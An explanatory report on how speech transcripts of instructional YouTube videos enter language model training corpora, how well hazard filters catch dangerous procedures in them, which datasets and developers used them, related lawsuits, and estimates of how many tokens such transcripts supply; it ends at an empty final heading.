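# Speech transcripts of instructional video as language model training data, and how they are filtered for hazardous content

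## How spoken narration becomes training text

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, partly on speech transcripts of instructional videos. The presenter in these videos usually talks while demonstrating a task, such as fitting a tap, pruning a pear tree or soldering a joint. Speech recognition programs such as Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, can turn this narration into text. Developers can then add the transcripts to the same training data as web pages, books and computer code.

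Much of the material in instructional videos is procedural content, meaning text that gives the steps, materials or conditions for carrying out a task. Nearly all of it is harmless and useful, but procedural content also includes instructions for doing something dangerous. Some developers now try to remove dangerous technical knowledge from training data. They built their tools mostly for written text, and few people have measured how well those tools work on speech.

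Language models read this text in a stage called pretraining. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining as training a model to predict the next token in a large body of unstructured text. This text is the pretraining corpus, and most of a model's general knowledge of the world comes from this stage. A token is the unit a model reads, either a word or a piece of one. An English token averages about four bytes, or about 0.8 of a word, so a thousand words make roughly 1,250 tokens. Modern corpora contain trillions of tokens.

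### Why developers want speech

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimates that the indexed web holds about 510 trillion tokens, with a range of 130 to 2,100 trillion. The largest training sets at the time held around 10 trillion tokens, but training sets had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. If that trend continued, developers would use up the public stock of human-written text between 2026 and 2032. OpenAI had already run short of reliable English text in 2021 and turned to transcribing YouTube videos, according to Techzine's *OpenAI trained GPT-4 on millions of hours of YouTube audio*, which relays a New York Times investigation.

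The amount of available speech is harder to estimate. Villalobos and colleagues also give a figure for video, equivalent to 1,350 trillion text tokens, which is more than twice the size of the indexed web. This figure covers video as a whole, while a transcript keeps only the words, so it doesn't measure how much text transcripts could provide.

Developers also have a reason to want speech for its content, apart from its quantity. The argument is that people will talk through a practical task on camera, such as re-hanging a door, far more readily than they would write an article about it. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Kandpal and colleagues trained small, otherwise identical models on several corpora and tested them on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. The model trained on their own openly licensed corpus scored 39.9, against 48.2 for one trained on FineWeb, a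 corpus of ordinary web pages. They cite earlier work which found that HellaSwag scores depend heavily on coverage of personal blogs, tutorials, hobbies and sports, and their corpus contains little of these. So how-to material seems to help a model, but the comparison can't show that speech is the best source of it, since the FineWeb model did better with written pages.

### One video, from upload to corpus

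Suppose a school laboratory technician films a twelve-minute lesson on pouring plates of agar, a jelly that biology classes use to grow harmless bacteria. The technician melts the agar, lets it cool a little, pours it into shallow dishes and waits for it to set. Holding a hand to the bottle, the technician says, "You want it about this warm, and then just tip it in, like so."

The technician uploads the file to a video platform, along with a title and a description. The platform runs its own recognizer over the soundtrack and, if that succeeds, publishes automatic captions. The technician may add a better set by hand. (Captions are any transcript that the platform holds, whoever or whatever wrote it.)

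Kandpal and colleagues publicly documented how they collected training text from YouTube. They chose over 2,000 channels by hand, because many uploaders attach open licences to material they don't own, and collected more than 1.1 million videos with 470,000 hours of content. They then transcribed all the videos with Whisper instead of using YouTube's captions. A developer with less time could download the captions.

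A caption file is a series of short lines, each with a time at which it should appear on screen. Once the developer strips out the times and joins the lines, the lesson is a plain text document. Dividing the size of Kandpal and colleagues' transcripts by their running time gives about 150 words a minute, so a twelve-minute agar lesson comes to about 1,800 words, or 2,300 tokens. The document contains only what the technician said, so it lacks the headings and bullet points common on web pages. A written protocol for the same task would probably have a list of materials and numbered steps, but the transcript is one long run of talk with the steps somewhere inside it. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (Freeburg, 2026) argues that a heading means a model doesn't have to infer where one part of a text ends and the next begins. A model trained on the agar transcript would have to infer those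 boundaries.

Developers next filter the text, search for near-duplicates, and decide how often to use each source in training. Kandpal and colleagues used the YouTube transcripts once and repeated many other sources six times. The transcripts made up 4.7 billion tokens, or 0.47 percent, of a training run of about a trillion tokens.

### Who or what wrote the transcript

A transcript of the agar lesson can come from the technician, the platform or the developer's own speech recognizer, and the three texts will differ.

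Captions from the uploader are the most likely to get technical words right, because the person who wrote them knows which substances were used. YouTube's help page *Add subtitles and captions* says uploaders can upload a finished file, type the words while watching, or paste in a script for the platform to match to the sound. The caption file holds words and times, and sometimes the position and style of the on-screen text or tags for sounds, such as [applause]. A script may omit the asides and corrections the presenter made while filming, and some uploaders stop captioning halfway. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) report in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* that many of the internet transcripts they inspected to train OpenAI's Whisper were partial or out of step with the audio.

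Automatic captions follow the speech more literally, including asides, and exist for many videos whose makers never thought about captions. Their main weakness is that they get words wrong, especially rare ones. They can also lack the formatting of written text. Radford and colleagues note that many recognizers of the time left out commas, question marks, paragraphs and capital letters, which are hard to predict from sound. The transcript of the agar lesson might be 1,800 lower-case words with no full stops.

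A developer who runs a speech recognizer gets a uniform style across millions of videos, can choose a better program than the platform's, and can run it again when an improved version comes out. This takes computing time, and the developer has to obtain the audio. *MiMo-Audio* (2025) describes an automated pipeline that includes speech recognition, built for a corpus of hundreds of millions of hours of audio, although that corpus was for a model that handles sound as well as text. The pipeline also has a separate step that identifies who is speaking when. Without such a step, a transcript can present a conversation between a teacher and a pupil as the words of one speaker.

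None of the three preserves the video's images. The transcript includes the technician's words "about this warm" and "like so" but omits the hand on the bottle. Any step the technician showed without describing is therefore missing for a model trained only on text.

In current collections, the platform's speech recognizer supplies most of the captions. Chen, Takamichi and colleagues (2026) gathered 1.1 million hours of YouTube audio for *YODAS v3*, using the uploader's captions where they existed and automatic ones otherwise. Uploaders' captions made up 3.7 percent of the data, down from 20 percent in the previous version. Chen and colleagues suspect that automatic captions have become good enough for people to stop writing their own. Two changes to their search could also have lowered the share. They favoured recent uploads, and they drew up a separate list of search words for each language,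 which balanced the hours more evenly between languages.

Developers can partly distinguish machine-made transcripts from human-written ones. YouTube's *Captions*, a documentation page for programmers, lists a label for each caption track, with "ASR" for automatic speech recognition and "standard" for a regular track. The "ASR" label identifies the platform's own machine output, but a standard track may also be machine-made, since an uploader can run a speech recognizer and upload the result. Radford and colleagues found machine-made transcripts across the internet and wrote rules to detect them, such as discarding any text entirely in capitals or entirely in lower case. Flattening removes the label unless the developer stores it separately, and Freeburg complains that published descriptions of corpora do not record how a document was processed before it was included.

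### Counting the errors

The usual measure of a recognizer's accuracy is its word error rate. Take a correct transcript, find the smallest number of word changes that separates it from the recognizer's output, and divide by the number of words in the correct transcript:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the correct transcript

Suppose the technician says these ten words:

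> pour the warm agar slowly into the dish and wait

and the recognizer produces:

> pour the warm auger slowly into dish and then wait

If a speech recognizer transcribes a ten-word sentence and substitutes "auger" for "agar", deletes the second "the" and inserts "then", it has made three errors, for a word error rate of 30 percent. Because insertions count as errors, the rate can pass 100 percent if a recognizer produces enough words that nobody said.

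The measure's main drawback for anyone interested in content is that it treats all words alike. Two of the three errors above are harmless, but the third removed the only technical term in the sentence. A recognizer that made only that mistake would have an error rate of just 10 percent. Differences of style also count as errors, even when the meaning is the same, as with "20 ml" and "twenty millilitres". Radford and colleagues therefore standardize both texts before comparing them, and on several datasets this alone cut the measured rate by up to half. A low word error rate is a good sign for a transcript overall, but it is weak evidence that the important nouns were transcribed correctly.

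### Two kinds of filter

A quality filter is a rule or classifier that removes text its designers consider badly written, garbled or useless for training. A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort documents into groups. One crude rule, used to build the popular web page corpus C4, kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark such as a full stop. Freeburg points out that this rule deletes headings. It would also delete all of an automatic transcript that had no punctuation.

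Kandpal and colleagues filtered their YouTube transcripts by language, length and abusive content, and removed email addresses and phone numbers. Of 1,129,692 transcripts, 998,104 remained. The agar lesson would very likely pass these checks. A calm, fluent explanation of something dangerous very likely would too, because the abuse classifier was trained on toxic online comments, which gives it no basis for flagging polite technical speech.

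A hazard filter is meant to catch that explanation. It is a rule or classifier that removes text containing dangerous technical knowledge, for example on biological weapons. Some filters use a keyword list, a set of terms whose presence causes a document to be removed or examined further. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a filter that starts with a keyword list and passes the documents it flags to a classifier.

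Two numbers describe how well such a filter works. Recall is the share of hazardous documents that it catches, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless documents that it wrongly flags. If ten of 1,000 transcripts are hazardous, and a filter flags eight of them along with 50 of the 990 harmless ones, its recall is 80 percent and its false positive rate is about 5 percent, but 50 of the 58 flagged transcripts are harmless. Because hazardous text is rare, even a small false positive rate can mean that most flagged documents are harmless. A biology lesson on growing bacteria, for example, is likely to be wrongly flagged.

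Developers can miss fewer hazardous documents if they accept removing more harmless ones. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately did this in the stricter version of their filter, which used only the keyword list and removed 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents. Those documents were web pages, so the percentage and the filter's success may not carry over to speech.

### What is still uncertain about this route

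Developers may not filter transcripts the way they filter web pages. Kandpal and colleagues report that they used different filters for each source, and that they ran their text-quality classifier on web pages but not on YouTube transcripts. If a developer doesn't publish its filtering choices, outsiders have to infer from other evidence whether transcripts went through a hazard filter.

A filter may also miss hazardous content in the transcripts it checks. If speech recognition transcribes "agar" as "auger", a keyword list containing "agar" will not match it. A classifier trained on articles and textbooks may not recognize a procedure in "just tip it in, like so". The size of these weaknesses has to be measured, but few studies have tested hazard filters directly on transcripts, so much of the evidence comes from experiments with other kinds of noisy or informal text.

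How much this matters depends on how much procedural content enters training data through transcripts. Transcripts made up 0.47 percent of Kandpal and colleagues' training run, but that figure includes lectures, reviews, video essays, speeches and vlogs as well as tutorials, so the procedural share is even smaller. A developer that transcribed more video could have a far larger share.

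## Finding out which training corpora contain video transcripts

Nobody can judge how well a developer filtered its video transcripts without first establishing that it trained on any. This is easy for a few corpora because their makers published the text and anyone can search it. The evidence is weaker for the best-known commercial models, and the most detailed account comes from reporters' unnamed sources.

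A published corpus is the best evidence. The next best sources are, in order, a developer's own papers and statements, the disclosures that the European Union and California now require, court filings, and press reports. This order is only rough, because a press report in which a company confirms something on the record is better evidence than an unproven allegation in a court filing.

### Corpora that anyone can search

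The nonprofit research group EleutherAI included video transcripts in a corpus it published for general use. *The Pile* (2021) describes the corpus, which combines 22 datasets and totals 825 GiB (about 886 gigabytes). Reporters later matched one of these datasets, YouTube Subtitles, to the original videos. *Apple, Nvidia, Anthropic Used Thousands of Swiped YouTube Videos to Train AI*, a 2024 investigation by Proof News, counted 173,536 videos from more than 48,000 channels. The subtitles total 489 million words and 5.7 gigabytes, about 0.6 percent of The Pile.

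The transcripts are captions that YouTube already held, often with translations into languages such as Japanese, German and Arabic. EleutherAI's founder, Sid Black, wrote a script that fetched them the way a viewer's browser does, so nobody had to run a speech recognizer. He found the videos with 495 search terms, including "cake recipe", "quantum chromodynamics" and "flat earth". This haphazard method brought in many instructional videos. Proof News found 871 from the educational series Crash Course and 140 from Professor Dave Explains, a channel of chemistry and other science tutorials. Uploaders have since deleted more than 12,000 of the videos, so an auditor can no longer check those transcripts against the audio.

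YouTube's terms prohibit automated access. None of the creators whom Proof News interviewed knew about the dataset. The Pile is now mostly of historical interest. Kandpal and colleagues write that copyright complaints have forced takedowns of it. Proof News found that it was gone from its official download site but still circulating on file-sharing services.

YouTube-Commons is larger, and its legal basis looks better. The French startup Pleias built it from videos whose uploaders had marked them CC BY, a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone reuse a work if they credit its author. Published figures for its size differ. Makaryan's *Transcribing YouTube Videos for LLM Training* gives over two million transcripts and nearly 30 billion words. The documentation of Oumi, a toolkit for training models, gives 22.7 million transcripts and nearly 45 billion words, with two different counts of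 the videos, 2.06 million and 3.16 million.

The larger video count fits the other figures better. Pleias supplied machine translations for nearly all the videos, in a set of seven languages that includes English, so each video should have about seven versions. Dividing 22.7 million transcripts by 3.16 million videos gives 7.2, while dividing by the smaller count gives 11. Most of the 45 billion words are therefore probably machine translations, and the original speech is roughly six billion words. Oumi's description doesn't name a speech recognizer or specify whether people or software produced the original transcripts.

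Some sources also describe the licence inaccurately. Makaryan calls the transcripts copyright-free, and an article from the AI Alliance, an industry and research group, refers to public domain videos, but under CC BY the author keeps the copyright. According to the same article, YouTube-Commons is part of Common Corpus, a much bigger Pleias collection of books, code and other text. A developer that trained on all of Common Corpus therefore trained on video transcripts, even if its paper doesn't mention them.

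Kandpal and colleagues considered YouTube-Commons for the Common Pile but rejected it because of what they call "license laundering". If someone copies the technician's agar lesson, uploads it to another channel and ticks the Creative Commons box, YouTube will display an open licence that the technician never granted, and any dataset that relies on the label will record it as genuine. They accepted only sources where they were confident that the licence information came from the copyright holder. They didn't reject the transcripts for being inaccurate or dangerous.

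Kandpal and colleagues' own YouTube collection also consists of CC BY videos, but only from about 2,000 channels that they picked by hand. YouTube-Commons draws on 721,136 channels, far more than a research team could inspect. The hand-picked collection covers a narrower range of speakers and subjects. Kandpal and colleagues warn that it may still include some wrongly licensed material, and that owners may have changed their licences since the team gathered the data in late 2024.

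The Common Pile also lets outsiders trace a video from its channel to a particular training run, because the release includes the raw corpus, the filtered version, the code, the proportions in which the sources were mixed, and the finished Comma models. Outsiders can read the transcripts in The Pile and YouTube-Commons, but have to look elsewhere to learn which models were trained on them.

### What developers have admitted

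Proof News read company papers and posts to find out which companies had trained models on The Pile. Apple, Nvidia and Salesforce had described doing so, and Apple had used it for OpenELM, a model released in April 2024. Publications by Bloomberg and Databricks showed that they had also trained on it.

Anthropic and Salesforce confirmed when asked that they had used The Pile. A spokesperson for Anthropic, which used it for its assistant Claude, said the dataset "includes a very small subset of YouTube subtitles" and argued that YouTube's terms cover direct use of the platform, which is different from using someone else's dataset. Salesforce said it had built its model for academic and research purposes. It later released the model to the public, and people have downloaded it at least 86,000 times. Nvidia declined to comment, and Apple, Bloomberg and Databricks didn't reply.

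This is strong evidence that the companies used The Pile and slightly weaker evidence that they used its subtitles, because a developer can leave out parts of the dataset. Anthropic's reply comes closest to confirming use of the subtitles, because its spokesperson brought them up and didn't claim that the company had removed them. None of this evidence shows what these companies used to train later models. Proof News cautions that it couldn't compile a full list of users, since AI companies seldom disclose their training data.

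Searching papers for the word "transcripts" can also mislead. Radford and colleagues used their transcripts to train Whisper, a speech recognition model, so their paper is not evidence about what any language model was trained on. A paper is evidence only if it connects the transcripts to the pretraining corpus of a particular language model.

### What the disclosure laws ask for

Two laws now require developers to publish descriptions of their training data. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission issued a template for these summaries in July 2025, in which providers list the kinds of data they used (text, images, audio, video), the large public datasets, and the internet domains that supplied most of the scraped material. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires a high-level summary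 of the datasets used to train a generative AI system, including their sources or owners, whether they contain copyrighted material, and how the developer cleaned or processed them.

Neither law gives transcripts their own category, so a developer could answer truthfully without revealing whether it used them. A company that transcribed a million videos with speech recognition software might list the result as text, because it trained its model on text, or as audio, because it downloaded audio. Google owns YouTube and could train on its content without scraping anything, so YouTube might not appear in Google's list of scraped domains.

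Some entries would still be informative. YouTube near the top of a domain list is a good lead, although the developer may have wanted the images rather than the speech. A named dataset such as The Pile or Common Corpus is better evidence if the reader knows what it contains. A mention of speech recognition among the processing steps for a language model's text would be the best evidence. The absence of all three is only weak evidence that the developer used no transcripts, since a summary can fill in a broad category without this much detail.

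### Lawsuits over words and lawsuits over pictures

Some lawsuits allege that developers transcribed videos to train language models, but more allege that developers used the footage to train video generators. News coverage tends to describe both as "scraping YouTube to train AI", but only the transcription suits directly concern the text used to train language models.

The main lawsuit over transcripts began on 2 August 2024, when David Millette, a YouTube creator from Massachusetts, sued OpenAI. His *Class Action Complaint* (2024) states that the company transcribed his videos to train its AI products. He also brought a parallel case against Google. According to Law360's *Google, OpenAI Accused Of Using YouTube Videos To Train AI*, he proposed to represent everyone in the United States whose videos the companies had transcribed and trained on without consent.

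In March 2025 Judge Edward Davila removed the state-law claims from the case against OpenAI. The plaintiffs hadn't fought to keep them, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Gets State Claims Cut From YouTubers' Copyright Lawsuit* (2025). The creators dropped a similar case against Nvidia at about the same time, according to Law360's case page *Millette v. OpenAI, Inc. et al*. By the end of August 2026, ChatGPT Is Eating the World's litigation tracker, *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026), also marked the Google case as voluntarily dismissed, but it had no such note for the OpenAI case. None of these steps required a judge to decide whether OpenAI had transcribed Millette's videos.

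A legal complaint is weak evidence on its own, because the plaintiff only has to allege things at that stage. It may also repeat evidence that has already been reported. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Faces Class Action Over Scraping YouTube to Train AI* (2025) reports that creators suing over Nvidia's video model Cosmos cited internal messages that the news site 404 Media had already published, so counting both the complaint and the 404 Media article would count the same evidence twice.

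The 2026 rulings mostly concern visual content. In August, a federal judge let creators proceed with a suit against Snap over models that make videos from text or images (MediaPost, *Judge Sides Against Snap In Scraping Battle*, 2026). In October, Judge Richard Seeborg denied a similar motion to dismiss by Apple (MediaPost, *Apple Must Face Suit Over YouTube Scraping*, 2026). TikTok's owner, ByteDance, also lost such a motion (Law360, *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*). In New York, another judge refused to dismiss a case against the video-generation company Runway (Law360, *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says*).

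On a motion to dismiss, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether the alleged conduct would break the law, so a ruling that a company "must face" a lawsuit is not a finding of guilt. Much of this litigation concerns section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Ted Entertainment's *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs' Class Action Complaint* (2026), a brief in a suit over OpenAI's video generator Sora, identifies five such measures on YouTube. They include tests that check whether a visitor is human and a "rolling cipher" that a video player has to solve before YouTube delivers the data.

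The companies argue that the videos were public all along. Chawake reported in July that Apple had made this argument (*Apple's defense in AI lawsuit*, 2026), and Nvidia had made a similar one in May, according to MLex's *Nvidia pushes to dismiss amended US DMCA claims over YouTube scraping* (2026). The judge in the Snap case rejected it, at least for now. By Ted Entertainment's account, the judge held that a video can be open to viewers and still have access controls on the underlying file. The court in the Sora case is scheduled to hear OpenAI's motion on 17 December 2026.

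The plaintiffs are complaining about video generators. A company that holds video files could transcribe the soundtracks, but saying that these defendants did so would be speculation. Two Massachusetts rulings from August 2026, which the same brief cites, apply similar reasoning to Suno, a music-generation company, and don't concern transcripts either.

The legal theory might still affect how developers obtain transcripts. A developer that wants audio for its own speech recognizer may have to get past the measures these courts are examining. Black's script for The Pile downloaded only the captions. If the creators win, downloading captions could look safer than transcribing audio, though YouTube's terms prohibit automated access either way. This is an inference from the rulings, and the judges did not decide it.

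Anyone using these cases as evidence should check what kind of model each one is about. Law360's *Apple Says YouTube AI Scraping Suit Fails Under DMCA* says the Apple suit concerns "large language model products", but MediaPost describes models that turn text into video. A reader who saw only the Law360 summary might wrongly record the suit as evidence about transcripts.

Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Fails to Escape Authors' AI Class Action Copyright Claims* (2026) reports on another case, in which Judge Jon Tigar in May 2026 allowed three authors to pursue claims that Nvidia had trained a language model, NeMo Megatron, on their books. The plaintiffs' law firm, Susman Godfrey, identifies the dataset as The Pile, which also includes video subtitles. If the case goes far enough, it could reveal whether Nvidia used the subtitles too. Until then, Nvidia's own publications are the better source.

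### The report about OpenAI and Google

The claim that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on YouTube transcripts comes from the New York Times investigation mentioned earlier, which Cade Metz, Cecilia Kang and colleagues published in April 2024. People with knowledge of the work said an OpenAI team used Whisper to transcribe more than one million hours of YouTube video and trained GPT-4 on the text. That is over twice the running time of the Common Pile's collection. Two of the sources said Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, personally helped collect the videos. Three said employees had discussed whether the plan might break YouTube's rules. Five people told the Times that Google had also transcribed YouTube videos for its models.

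OpenAI responded that it curates a unique dataset for each of its models. Confino (2024) asked OpenAI about the matter again for the Fortune article *Longtime AI critic Gary Marcus sees a 'Shakespearean tragedy'*. A spokesperson didn't answer specific questions about YouTube but said that the company draws on publicly available data, partnerships and, potentially, synthetic data.

Google told the Times that it trains its models on some YouTube content, under agreements with creators. It told Fortune that it had seen unconfirmed reports about OpenAI, and that YouTube's terms prohibit unauthorized scraping or downloading. YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, said he didn't know whether OpenAI had used YouTube data, but that doing so would violate the platform's rules. Meta, which the Times also examined, replied that it had billions of publicly shared images and videos from Instagram and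 Facebook, but didn't mention transcripts.

The report deserves considerable weight because it gives a quantity and names a tool, a model and an executive, and because OpenAI had two chances to deny it and didn't. But the Times cites only people's accounts for the transcription, whereas it had recordings of Meta's meetings and an internal message about Google's terms of service. The report also leaves out most of what an auditor would want to know: which videos OpenAI picked, whether it kept the transcripts for later models, and what filters it applied to them.

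Google's answer confirms only that its models learned from YouTube in some form, which could mean transcripts, sound or pictures. When the Wall Street Journal asked Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, whether the company had used YouTube videos to train Sora, she said she wasn't sure. Her remark is often quoted, but it concerns a video generation model and isn't evidence about GPT-4's training data.

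### Transcripts that arrive with ordinary web pages

A developer that takes no data from YouTube can still have video transcripts in its training data. Universities post them beside recorded lectures, broadcasters post them under interviews, and a school technician might post the script of an agar video on the school's website. A web crawler, a program that copies pages in bulk, will store these with everything else, and the developer will then count them as web text.

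Even a carefully assembled corpus like the Common Pile can include video transcripts outside its YouTube collection. Kandpal and colleagues also took text from 52 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They kept pages that carried an open licence marker and checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand to make sure the licence covered everything there. A lecture transcript on one of those sites would have passed these checks and appeared under web pages instead of YouTube.

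A web crawl can contain as much transcript text as a dedicated transcript dataset, even if transcripts are a small share of the crawl. The web-crawl portion of *The Pile* is 227 GiB, about 43 times the size of YouTube Subtitles. If transcripts made up 2.3 percent of that text, the crawl would contain as much transcript text as YouTube Subtitles. That percentage is hypothetical, and the actual share would have to be measured.

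Removing duplicates may not catch two versions of the same lesson. Kandpal and colleagues treated two documents as duplicates if they shared more than 90 percent of their 20-word sequences. Each changed word can break 20 of those sequences, so nine or ten scattered differences in an 1,800-word lesson are enough to bring the overlap below the threshold. The technician's script and a Whisper transcript of the same lesson would easily differ by that much, so the corpus would keep both.

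An auditor with access to the text can search it for clues such as time codes at regular intervals, bracketed sound tags, and web addresses that contain the word "transcript". This will miss pages whose authors edited the speech into ordinary prose, but it is still a better check than asking whether a developer collected data from YouTube. A developer can truthfully answer no and still have many transcripts in the web pages it collected.

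The table sets out the main claims and what is still missing from each.

| Corpus or developer | Claim | Type of evidence | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile (YouTube Subtitles) | Captions from 173,536 videos, 489 million words | Published corpus, examined by Proof News | Which developers left this part out |
| YouTube-Commons | CC BY videos; 30 or 45 billion words, probably mostly translations | Published corpus, described by Makaryan and Oumi | How many licences are genuine; who or what wrote the originals |
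| Common Pile (YouTube) | 1.1 million CC BY videos from over 2,000 channels, transcribed with Whisper | Published corpus and paper by Kandpal and colleagues | Whether any wrongly licensed videos remain |
| Anthropic, Salesforce | Trained on The Pile | Company statements to Proof News | Whether later models used transcripts |
| Apple, Nvidia, Bloomberg, Databricks | Trained on The Pile | The companies' own papers and posts, found by Proof News | Whether they kept the subtitles |
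| Developers covered by EU or California law | Must describe their training data in public | Legally required disclosure | Whether a broad category such as "text" includes transcripts |
| OpenAI | Transcribed over a million hours of YouTube for GPT-4 | Unnamed sources in the Times, via the NZ Herald; Millette's *Class Action Complaint* | Which videos, which later models, what filtering |
| Google | Transcribed YouTube videos for its models | Unnamed sources in the Times; Google confirms using "some YouTube content" | Whether that content includes transcripts, and how many |
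| Snap, ByteDance, Apple, Runway | Scraped YouTube to train video generators | Court filings and preliminary rulings | Whether the allegations are true; whether anyone transcribed the sound |
| Any corpus built from web crawls | Contains transcripts that people posted on web pages | Inference from how crawlers work | What share of the text they make up |

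## Estimating how much procedural content transcripts add

A million hours of video yields about 11 billion tokens of transcript, or roughly 0.1 percent of a pretraining corpus of ten trillion tokens. Most of that text doesn't teach anyone to do anything. To estimate how much of it does, and how much might be dangerous, an auditor can multiply five quantities:

> hazardous procedural tokens = hours of video × tokens per hour × instructional share × share with usable steps × share on hazardous subjects

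Good data exist for the hours and the tokens per hour. The instructional share has to be estimated mostly from uploaders' labels, which are unreliable. The values below for usable steps and hazardous subjects are assumptions, and readers can substitute their own.

### From hours to tokens

The Common Pile gives the best conversion rate, because Kandpal and colleagues published both the running time of their YouTube videos and the size of the resulting text. They transcribed a little over 470,000 hours, and the raw transcripts came to 21.5 gigabytes:

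> 21.5 billion bytes / 470,000 hours = about 45,700 bytes per hour
>
> 45,700 bytes / 4 bytes per token = about 11,400 tokens per hour

That is about 9,000 words an hour. The team reports that 18.6 gigabytes of filtered transcripts became 4.7 billion tokens, which also fits the figure of four bytes per token.

This rate is probably too high for YouTube in general, because Kandpal and colleagues picked channels where people talk. In other videos, a gardener may prune a tree for five minutes without speaking. If half the running time were silent, the rate would drop to 5,700 tokens an hour.

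The number of hours of video predicts the amount of text much better than the number of videos does. In *MERLOT*, Zellers, Lu and colleagues (2021) collected six million YouTube videos to train a model on speech and video frames together. They cut the transcripts into 180 million segments of 32 tokens, or about 5.8 billion tokens in total and 960 per video. The Common Pile got nearly as much raw text, about 5.4 billion tokens, from only 1.1 million videos. Its videos average 25 minutes, while Zellers and colleagues discarded any longer than 20 minutes. An auditor who knew only how many videos a developer had transcribed could therefore misjudge the amount of text by a factor of five.

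### How many hours there are

The million hours that OpenAI reportedly transcribed are a small part of what YouTube holds. Pew Research Center's *Popular YouTube channels produced a vast amount of content* (2019) counted 48,486 hours of new video in a single week from popular channels alone, a pace that would produce a million hours in 21 weeks. Only 17 percent of the videos were entirely in English, so if those were of average length, the channels would need more than two years to produce a million hours in English.

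YouTube doesn't publish its total size, so researchers estimate it by guessing video addresses, as Zheng, Keeney and colleagues (2026) describe in *TubeStats and TokStats*. Every video has an 11-character identifier, and YouTube's search engine ignores capitalization in these identifiers. A program can search for random identifiers until it has found enough real videos for a sample. Searching for identifiers that contain a hyphen is faster, because the search engine can find these videos from only the characters before the hyphen.

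*One Platform, Four Languages* (McGrady, Zheng and Zuckerman, 2025) used the faster method to sample 246,381 public videos. It cites an estimate of nearly 15 billion videos on the platform in June 2024, up from about 10 billion at the end of 2022. *TubeCensus* (2026) sampled 34,000 channels, found a weighted average of 46.3 videos per channel, and multiplied that by the 106 million channels on its list. The result, between 4.39 and 5.34 billion videos, is a floor because it excludes any channel missing from the list.

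These figures give a rough upper limit on the number of tokens in English transcripts. McGrady and colleagues used Whisper to identify the language of each video, and it classified 13.7 percent of the sample as English with confidence. An earlier study by the same group put the English share at 20.1 percent. The videos confidently classified as English last 635 seconds on average. At those two shares, 15 billion videos would include 360 to 530 million hours of English video. If these videos had as much speech per hour as those in the Common Pile, their transcripts would total four to six trillion tokens.

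The real amount must be much lower, because much of YouTube is music or game footage without commentary. But even a tenth of the ceiling would be at least 400 billion tokens, about 35 times the amount in a million hours. Transcripts are a small share of known corpora because developers have transcribed little of YouTube. Google, which owns YouTube, could most easily transcribe more.

About 12 percent of the English videos in McGrady and colleagues' sample last more than 20 minutes. The sample's breakdown by length implies that these videos account for at least 60 percent of the hours, even if every shorter video is as long as its bracket permits. A category's share of videos can therefore differ greatly from its share of hours, which determines how much text it contributes.

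### What share is instructional

The most relevant count comes from The Atlantic's *At Least 15 Million YouTube Videos Have Been Snatched by AI Companies*, which found more than 15.8 million videos in at least 13 datasets that AI developers and researchers share. Nearly one million of them, about 6 percent, were how-to videos. These would contain about two billion tokens of speech if they were as long as the average English video, or about one billion at the MERLOT rate of 960 tokens per video.

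This count covers videos that people have collected for AI, which is a big advantage over a sample of all of YouTube. It doesn't show that any language model was trained on the videos' transcripts. According to The Atlantic's *Search Millions of YouTube Videos Used to Train Generative AI* (2025), companies may leave out some of a dataset's videos when they develop a product.

The share also depends on what the collector was looking for. Zellers and colleagues wanted variety, so they combined videos from HowTo100M, an older collection of instructional videos, with vlogs and YouTube's own suggestions for topics such as "science" and "home improvement". Their model did worse when trained on instructional videos alone. That model learned from images as well as words, so the result may not hold for a language model, but it gives a developer some reason not to fill a corpus with tutorials.

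Random samples avoid the collector's preferences, but researchers must then rely on the category each uploader picked. In McGrady and colleagues' sample, 45 percent of the English videos were in "People & Blogs", the default for uploaders who don't choose. Of the rest, 3.78 percent were in "Howto & Style" (2.1 percent of all the English videos) and 8.39 percent were in "Education" (4.6 percent of all the English videos).

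Neither category matches the set of instructional videos relevant to this estimate. "Education" includes history lectures, which contain no procedure, and "Howto & Style" presumably includes fashion videos. A lesson on changing brake pads could easily be in "Autos & Vehicles", and the technician's agar lesson might be in "Education", "Science & Technology" or the default category.

Researchers checked the labels by watching videos and found them inaccurate. *Dialing for Videos* (McGrady, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) describes the same group's first random sample, part of which people categorized by hand. According to the Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure's *5 Main Takeaways from Randomly Sampling YouTube* (2023), uploaders had labelled just under 13 percent of the videos as gaming, but the people who watched them put nearly 30 percent in that category. If uploaders mislabelled how-to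 videos at the same rate, the 2.1 percent above would become about 5 percent. There is no particular reason to expect the same rate, though, since people who make tutorials want viewers to find their videos and may label them more carefully.

*Aggregate data, by uploader-chosen category*, a table on a personal blog about copyright, gives shares of running time for about 10,000 videos. "Education" makes up 5.84 percent of the videos but 8.97 percent of the hours, because its videos are longer than average, at 16 minutes. "Howto & Style" makes up 3.44 percent of the videos, so if those are of average length, the two categories together account for about 12 percent of the hours. I give a blog less weight than the university samples, but hours are the right measure for estimating the amount of text.

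A reasonable range for unselected video is therefore 2 to 12 percent, with the Atlantic's 6 percent in the middle. The range can't be applied with confidence to the Common Pile, whose makers chose its channels by hand. An estimate for the Common Pile would require categorizing a sample of its transcripts, which anyone can do because the text is public.

### Usable steps and hazardous subjects

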